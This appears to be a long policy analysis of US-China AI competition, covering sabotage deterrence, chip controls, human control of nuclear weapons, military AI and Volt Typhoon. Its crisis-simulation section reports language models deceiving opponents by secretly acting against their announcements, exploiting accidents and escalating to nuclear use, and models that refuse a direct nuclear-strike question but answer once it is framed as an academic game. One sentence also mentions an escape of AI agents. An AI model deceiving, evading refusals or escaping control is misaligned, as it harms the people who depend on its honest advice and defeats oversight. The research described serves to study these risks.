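Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon replies that if we may imagine any capability that physics allows, no policy offers protection and there is little left to discuss. This is a sensible rule for planning, but it cannot rule out a surprise. His case is strongest for forces that are already hard to find and destroy. A state that suddenly learned its forces were vulnerable would need time to fix them, and Fearon accepts that this period could add danger as well as expense.

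His argument still leaves the two countries much to compete over. He grants that AGI could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent considers less than vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Washington might accept less risk for Taiwan than for its own territory, so a lead in AGI could decide who controls Taiwan without threatening the survival of either country. The two governments' incentives would still be opposed, but over a smaller prize than advocates of racing usually assume.

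### The uncertain years before AGI

Before AGI arrives, governments may know little about how close a rival is to building it. Sarah Kreps, also writing in the collection, thinks this period is the most dangerous. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises. She concludes, unusually, that faster development could be safer, provided each side can see roughly what the other is doing. Once AGI exists, she hopes governments will use it to simulate crises and learn how a rival might interpret a sanction or a blockade.

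Kreps's argument depends heavily on that proviso. She assumes that rivals can observe signs such as test results, training scale and energy use. She acknowledges that a state may lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secret, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A race tends to make governments more secretive, so they could get the speed she wants without the openness that is supposed to make it safe.

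Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. Companies that once held models back for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks, he writes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stated in their 2025 policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He also thinks haste makes a preventive attack more likely. Cold War rivals had years to develop deterrence and get used to talking to each other, but an AI lead could change within weeks. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the sort of accident he warned about, although that does not establish that competition caused it.

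The two also expect different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If 20 years of uncertainty lie ahead, shortening that period could prevent several crises. But if the period is only a year or two, acceleration removes little uncertainty and leaves less time for testing.

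China's leaders may not share either timetable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* observes that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. While that doubt lasts, Beijing has less reason to attack an American project. But an American breakthrough would also shock Beijing more and leave it less time to consider its response.

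### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this fear of a rival's breakthrough into a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project through which the other tried to dominate it. An attack might start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged might never start it.

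The threat of sabotage needs a red line, an act that would trigger the attack, and Hendrycks has suggested intelligence recursion. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development, replies that this leaves the attacker very little time. Developers already use AI to help with research and hand over a little more of it each month, so a rival may never see a clear moment to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

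Sabotage may also be too weak. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run fails can restart from a saved copy. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose a project costs 5 and success is worth 100. If sabotage stops the project 90 percent of the time, an attempt is still worth 5 on average (10 percent of 100, minus the cost), so the government goes ahead. Sabotage has to work more than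 95 percent of the time to deter it, unless the rival also threatens further punishment. But further punishment brings the two countries closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their plan. They argue that a government that feared for its survival would consider sabotage anyway, and that it would be safer if both sides had already discussed what would provoke it. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think sabotage can be useful even if it only slows a project and pushes the developer towards less risky methods.

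Abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to sabotage, but a declared policy of sabotage could still make things worse. Mazarr notes that nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Officials would have to watch for signs of a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own, and a false alarm could lead them to attack a project that threatened nobody. Governments can discuss red lines without promising to attack, and doing so seems useful with or without MAIM.

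MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. These are much easier to detect than progress in software. But the limit would also delay harmless and useful AI, which makes it close to the general slowdown that both governments have resisted.

### Preparing to come second

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the US government make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They model the strategy on the Cold War, when the superpowers became safer partly by making their own forces more likely to survive an attack.

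This eases the commitment problem by reducing what a winner could take. A country that can withstand cyberattacks, keep its power stations running and retaliate after a first strike does not need to rely on the winner's promises. It is also better placed to wait and see whether a rival's breakthrough is as powerful as it looks. Unlike an agreement, the strategy works without Chinese consent, and some of the money would be well spent even if AGI never arrived.

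Rideout conflicts directly with MAIM over the protection of AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening their projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, because MAIM requires each side to remain able to disable the other's projects. A buried, heavily guarded American data centre would be a sensible precaution under Rideout, but a Chinese official who believed in MAIM might see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Washington could reduce this problem by spending first on protecting hospitals, power grids and military communications, which does less to speed up a race.

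A country might spend heavily on resilience and still fall behind if an AI system could invent new kinds of attack faster than people could build defences. Resilience is most promising if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, because countries would then have some time to respond to each new threat.

### Chips, copied models and rare earths

So far the two governments have competed mainly through trade. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the restrictions partly to officials' concern about the arrival of AGI. If Brundage is right that computing power would limit a state with stolen models, these controls matter even when American secrets leak.

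American policy has since both loosened and tightened. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In September 2026 CNAS (2026) described Washington as still debating whether and how to restrict China's access to the best chips. By November his Commerce Department was restricting remote access to advanced chips. The H200 decision suggests that Washington's incentives are less fully opposed to China's than some of its rhetoric implies, because a government certain that AGI would settle the contest would be unlikely to sell its rival the means of reaching it.

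American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying them through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of this involving DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, and they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Anthropic's essay on American leadership in 2028 argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

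If distillation works well, being first is less valuable because a rival can follow more cheaply. That should weaken the case for racing. But distillation also gives American companies a reason to keep their best models private. Beijing would then know less about what those models can do, which would increase the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

China's strongest reply has been to use its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic and military products. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven of them. In October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and China suspended the wider rules for a year but kept the April ones. The United States suspended a rule that had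 extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

This truce resembles restraint in a repeated game, since each side could quickly hurt the other again. It might not survive a shift in power, because it relies on mutual dependence. If the United States found other sources of rare earths, or China learned to make equally good chips, that country could end the truce with little harm to itself. Both are working towards that independence.

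### Restraint when one side must lose

The US and China have opposing incentives over who gets a decisive weapon first, since only one of them can. But they can both lose a war fought over that race, which leaves room for limits on how they compete.

The most obvious limit is a ban on attacking data centres. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for a promise alone to solve the problem. A pledge against bombs and missiles would be fairly easy to monitor, because the victim would notice an attack and usually know who was responsible. Covert sabotage would be harder to monitor. The editors' summary of Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection notes that a government may be unable to identify the source of a cyberattack or an assassination, which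 weakens any threat to retaliate.

The commitment problem applies to this pledge too. While neither country is close to AGI, both lose little by keeping the pledge. If one came within weeks of what its rival considered a decisive lead, the rival would have its strongest reason to break the pledge and attack. The pledge would then depend on the rival fearing retaliation and believing it could survive coming second. Fearon's case for the continuing power of nuclear weapons gives leaders a reason to believe their country could survive that.

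Less obviously, the two governments may also share an interest in preventing the theft of AI models. Each would like to steal the other's best model, but neither wants a terrorist group or a smaller state to steal it. Brundage suggests that both might even prefer strong security on both sides, just as each generally prefers that the other's nuclear weapons be well guarded. He raises the possibility of testing secure chip designs openly so that either country could use the results. Intelligence agencies in both countries would have to give up some opportunities for spying, which a government that thought it was behind would find particularly hard to accept.

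## Nuclear decisions and military AI in a crisis

The American and Chinese armed forces could still stumble into a war that neither government wanted, even with a pledge to leave data centres alone. This danger does not depend on AGI, because both militaries already use simpler AI in intelligence, command and weapons. According to *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026), AI appeals to militaries because it can process intelligence faster, make uncrewed vehicles more independent and shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, also warns that this speed leaves commanders less time to decide and makes escalation more likely.

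Each military therefore has a mixed incentive. Both would be safer if they kept slow human checks on their decisions, but neither wants to be the slower side in a battle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an unintended war in a crisis is 1 percent if both keep these checks, 2 percent if one side drops them and 4 percent if both do. A side that drops its checks alone gains 3 from being faster, and its rival loses 3.

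| Cost of a war to each country | Both keep checks | Drops them alone | Keeps them alone | Both drop them | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 1 | −5 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | −4 | −5 | −11 | −16 | Harmony |

If each country's loss from a war would be 100, each does better by dropping the checks whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both kept them. If the loss would be 400, because both sides would use nuclear weapons, each does better by keeping the checks whatever its rival does. Two governments can therefore sincerely want to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons while they compete to automate everything else. But a conventional war between nuclear powers may turn nuclear, so officials deciding how much to speed up their conventional forces cannot be sure which row of the table applies.

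### False warnings

A false warning begins when software misclassifies something harmless as an attack. Staff have minutes to assess the alarm before they pass it to their leaders, who may put forces on alert as a precaution. The rival sees the alert without knowing the reason for it and raises its own readiness. This looks to the first government like confirmation that the alarm was real.

Even a very accurate system gives false alarms if it processes enough events. Suppose it processes 100,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and missile tests, and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of them, or ten a year. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, there would be 10,000 false alarms for every real attack.

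Staff can guard against false alarms by waiting for a second source to confirm a warning. If an AI system gives ten false alarms a year and a separate radar wrongly confirms one in a hundred, about one false alarm would be confirmed each decade. But two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and if the second wrongly confirms half of the first one's false alarms, five would be confirmed every year. A crisis makes errors more likely because both sides move their forces in ways that are rare in the training data. If activity rose fivefold for a month and the error rate doubled, the first system would give about eight false alarms in that month, when leaders would be most inclined to believe them.

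In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Better software might have avoided that error, and fewer false alarms would make both the United States and China safer. However, an officer whose system had been right for ten years might be slower than Petrov to doubt it.

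Neither the US nor China gains from the other's false alarms, so each has reason to want its rival's warning system to work well. But it is hard for them to help each other, because a government that explained what confuses its sensors would also reveal how to deceive them. Each government already has to worry about hackers planting a false alarm.

### Decisions at machine speed

Faster analysis by AI could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time to assess the warning from 15 minutes to 5, a president has 25 minutes to think instead of 15. But armed forces also want to use the saved time to act before the enemy does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought AI for this purpose. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on a machine's recommendations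 unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make.

When both sides respond faster, diplomacy has less time to work. If each reply in a confrontation takes six hours, ten replies take two and a half days, and the leaders have time to call each other. If each takes ten minutes, ten replies take less than two hours, and commanders might have crossed several thresholds before either leader understood how the confrontation began.

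Qi adds that the weaker side might hurry if AI-assisted surveillance seemed able to find its nuclear forces, because it might fear losing them unless it used them first. Faster analysis on one side could then push the other to decide faster, even if the other side had no AI.

Governments often want to decide quickly because they fear being slower than their rival, and reassurance could in principle reduce that fear. But neither government can observe how long the other's officers take to think, so a promise to decide slowly would be very hard to verify, and either side could break it in the first hour of a war.

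### Uncrewed vehicles at close quarters

An American drone boat might have instructions to approach any unidentified vessel to within 500 metres, and a Chinese one might have instructions to block anything that comes within a kilometre of the ship it is guarding. The two could collide while following their instructions. If they were travelling towards each other at 30 knots each, they would cover the last kilometre between them in about 32 seconds. An operator with a poor radio link might see only that the boat had stopped transmitting, and both commanders might suspect an attack.

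Past incidents suggest that governments tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within days. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

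Using uncrewed craft may also make commanders bolder. Suppose crewed ships have two dangerous encounters a year, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to fighting, for an annual risk of about 2 percent. If uncrewed craft have only a tenth of that chance per encounter but have thirty encounters a year, the annual risk is about 3 percent. Uncrewed craft reduce the overall risk only if governments do not respond by taking many more risks.

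### The Biden-Xi statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, as Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) reports. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. According to the White House readout, the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

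Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, argue that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement but not adherence to the policy. On this reading, the statement is a case of parallel restraint, because each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control and would have done so without the other's promise.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a US president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

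But a government might be tempted to automate parts of its nuclear command. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find nuclear threats more credible when an automated system backs them (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Both advantages would matter most to a country that feared a disarming attack. China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so its restraint may depend partly on confidence that enough of its weapons would survive. If AI undermined that confidence, parallel restraint might no longer be enough, and the two governments would have to negotiate.

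### What the statement allows

Using AI in early warning is compatible with the 2024 statement, even though a warning may shape the decisions that follow. A president told that missiles are 20 minutes away still decides whether to retaliate, but relies on what the software has classified as a missile. The 2022 American policy is stricter because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision. China and the United States could jointly adopt that wording, but they would have to agree on what counts as critical.

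AI that recommends conventional targets also falls outside the statement. Some of those targets may have a nuclear role, such as China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American system might recommend striking a DF-26 unit because the unit threatened ships, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was attacking their nuclear forces. A person would have approved the strike, and people would control any nuclear response, so the two governments could fight a nuclear war without violating the statement.

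Whether a hurried approval counts as human control is harder to judge. Suppose an officer reviews 2,000 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 14 seconds for each. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong and the officer catches half of the errors, the officer approves 50 mistaken strikes. Nuclear decisions would be far fewer, but the same problem arises if an adviser has only seconds to accept an assessment. Petrov had an independent reason to disagree with his computer. A useful definition of human control would require an independent basis for disagreeing and enough time to act on it.

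Public accounts of the 2026 summits do not repeat the nuclear sentence. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported a broader understanding on major military operations, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military uses of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said which actions are "major" or how much human involvement is enough.

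Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, where it may be that neither side wants the extra speed of AI. It is less convincing for conventional operations, where an extra human check could let the other side fire first.

Chinese analysts value the 2024 statement more than its modest wording might suggest. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, calls it a precedent showing that the two countries can agree on matters of survival despite their rivalry. Qi sees it as a political foundation for further work but argues that the hardest problem is AI spread through many parts of a large system of people and machines. Keeping the final decision in human hands addresses only one of those parts.

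### AI models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test what AI models would recommend in a crisis. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. Both sides moved simultaneously. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

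All the games included nuclear signalling, such as alerts or threatening postures. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents backed down after only about a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Payne also simulated accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models later tried to exploit their accidents, reasoning that the opponent might now think them dangerously unpredictable. Full nuclear war appeared three times in the models' records. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step and an accident turned it into full war.

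GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances in open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A model that looks restrained in a test without a deadline may therefore behave differently in a crisis when time is short. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

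The rates are weak evidence of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. There were only 21 games, and each model's percentages come from 14 appearances. The instructions gave leaders personalities, including one prone to risk, and some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not return. Every game also produced a winner. Under those conditions, a model's use of nuclear weapons may reflect the rules of a contest more than how it would advise a government. Developers have also released newer models since then.

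Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much larger but simpler test. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences about the threat. They put each prompt to every model five times, shuffling the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

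In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of responses. The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not threats to use them, although Payne's games suggest that a threat is more likely to bring escalation than retreat. A leader who followed a model's recommendation to make a threat could keep full control over the use of nuclear weapons and still make the crisis worse.

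The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this variation between countries may reflect their real policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

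Neither government can conclude from the study that escalation is a fault of the other country's models. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, chose them least often. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, did find different patterns in Chinese and Western models. However, it counts hostile rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its results may not apply to a nuclear crisis. All eight models in the simulation escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and stressing legal and moral norms made escalation much less common.

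Small changes in presentation can also weaken a safeguard. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in a contest between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese staffs using the same model in their own languages might therefore get different advice.

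Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what diplomats do, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier run a wargame that included national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts in a US-China crisis. These results are a good reason to test any military advisory system repeatedly, under time pressure and in the languages its users speak. Washington and Beijing could exchange testing methods without revealing which systems their armed forces use.

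### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a simpler version of the uncrewed-vehicle problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other and sometimes collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships following the other navy's vessels to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Commanders promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. Officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

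The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail, so both navies could gain from it while continuing to compete. In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries adopted similar rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Neither set of rules is legally binding.

They have not ended dangerous behaviour. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, whether or not the pilots fly safely. Both countries have an interest in avoiding a collision, but a Chinese commander who wants the surveillance to stop may find some danger useful for discouraging it. The American and Soviet navies had more equal reasons to want safe encounters because both operated around the world.

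Such rules would need some rewriting to cover uncrewed craft. The 1972 agreement defines a ship partly by its crew and covers only "manned" aircraft. Its rules also rely on commanders' judgement, whereas a drone boat needs a precise distance and instructions for when another vessel breaks the rules. The two governments could require uncrewed craft to identify themselves, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and move away if they lose contact with their operators.

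Each side could check most limits on movement by watching how the other's craft behaved, without seeing the software. Such limits are therefore more promising than a pledge to make decisions slowly. A government whose craft made a deliberate approach might still blame a software fault, as it can now blame a pilot, so the two militaries would need to compare records after a collision.

The US and China may soon have a military channel for discussing AI in a crisis. At the September 2026 summit, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi also asked for regular contact between the militaries, as DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports. Qi proposes using a crisis line, like the new incident channel, to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading,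 and leaving arguments about blame for later. Each message would give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the sender's confidence about the cause and the steps it is taking to contain the problem. The two sides could agree on this format before they agreed on any limits.

### Positions on autonomous weapons

Both governments say that people should remain responsible for the use of force, but neither has accepted a binding limit that would require it to give up much. A US Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before deployment. Under this wording, the appropriate level of human judgment can be very low when, for instance, a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

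China calls for humans to keep control of military AI and for the United Nations to develop widely accepted rules. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described these as lethal systems that, among other things, operate without any human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still automate a great deal.

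The two countries have moved away from joint political statements. Both endorsed a call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the main document and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

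The United States and China have also stood apart from the majority at the UN. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported one General Assembly resolution on the subject. In November 2025, the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, after supporting similar ones in 2023 and 2024. China abstained. In Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

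American policy is encouraging wider use of these weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Pete Hegseth, head of the US defence department, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills that would protect human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Qi describes an equally firm Chinese commitment to "intelligentization", the government's term for building AI into the armed forces.

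American analysts disagree about how much diplomacy can achieve. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommends negotiating risk-reduction measures with China while limiting China's military AI and improving America's. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rates the potential for the two countries to cooperate on norms for AI-enabled war as "low". It favours a larger American lead on the grounds that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom.

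Xiao argues that such policies contribute to the problem. She sees a security dilemma in which Washington restricts Chinese technology in the name of security and Beijing takes the restrictions as an attempt to contain it. She proposes that each government state clearly which areas are too sensitive for cooperation, then stop expanding them. Qi is less hopeful about trust and doesn't expect either side to give up a military advantage unilaterally. He suggests starting with a joint principle that states should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions, even before anyone knows how to enforce it.

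## Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

Any rule on when states may use AI-enabled weapons would have to cover hacking, which the United States and China already do to each other in peacetime. According to the news site Arab48, Trump told reporters after the May 2026 summit that each country does such things to the other and that Beijing does not know about everything the Americans do.

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and communications. An intruder in one of these systems may want to copy information, prepare to shut the system down in a war, or shut it down now. The US and Chinese governments' incentives depend on the intruder's purpose and on how far the damage would spread.

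### Gain, loss and rebound

The incentive depends largely on what the attacker gains, what the victim loses, and how much damage comes back to the attacker, here called the rebound. The numbers in the table are invented, and each government gets 0 if neither attacks.

| Operation | Gain | Victim's loss | Rebound | Attacks alone | Only the rival attacks | Both attack | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
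| Spying on the rival's government | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | Deadlock |
| Preparing to cut off its electricity | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Damaging a system both rely on | 4 | 5 | 6 | −2 | −5 | −7 | Harmony |

A government does better by attacking, whatever its rival does, if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the harm that rebounds on it. Both governments would be better off with a ban on such attacks if the victim's loss plus that harm exceeds the attacker's gain.

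In this domain, US and Chinese incentives conflict over espionage. Each government wants to read the other's secrets and keep its own, and neither has offered to stop. In the table, both prefer mutual spying to none because each values what it learns more than what it loses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the United States the world's largest "hacking empire", citing the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In a 2025 assessment quoted by MeriTalk, US intelligence agencies call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to US networks.

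The US and China have mixed incentives when it comes to preparing for wartime sabotage. Both would be safer if neither had access to the other's power stations, but each would like to have that access if war came. Their incentives align most closely on systems whose failure would hurt both, such as global finance, or nuclear command, where interference could start a nuclear war.

Whether an intrusion is spying or preparation for an attack depends on the intruder's purpose, which the victim cannot see. An intruder who enters a power company's network to learn about it may be able to damage it later. The United States and China have argued for years about one such group of intruders.

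### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, an American territory with large military bases in the western Pacific. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) states with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. A joint statement published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) describes a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards preparing for such disruption.

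The agencies inferred the purpose mainly from which targets the intruders chose and how little they did once inside. A water company, for example, has few secrets that a foreign government would want. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

China denies any involvement. In *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning cited Chinese technical reports that Volt Typhoon is an international ransomware gang, criminals who disable computers and demand payment. The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* reports that Trellix, a security company, objected that the Chinese reports had misrepresented its research. The ransomware explanation also fits the behaviour badly, because extortionists have to announce themselves to get paid and these intruders stayed quiet for years.

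The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. According to the passage quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. Beijing called the article disinformation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025) also accuses the United States of attacking China's critical infrastructure.

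The public evidence favours the American account of Volt Typhoon, but it does not show that only China prepares attacks on critical infrastructure. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid, and American planners would have similar reasons to want access to China's.

Exposure has not stopped Chinese hacking of US infrastructure. In October, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described research that traced a three-year operation, and cited sources who said it had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The same month, a CISA official said hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity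 Tech Cyber Threat*.

*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China wants this access to critical infrastructure for leverage in peacetime as well as for disruption in war. These aims conflict because a threat to a power grid deters only a government that knows about it, but revealing the access gives that government a chance to remove it. This also makes it hard for either side to offer to trade away its access in a negotiation.

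### How AI changes the calculation

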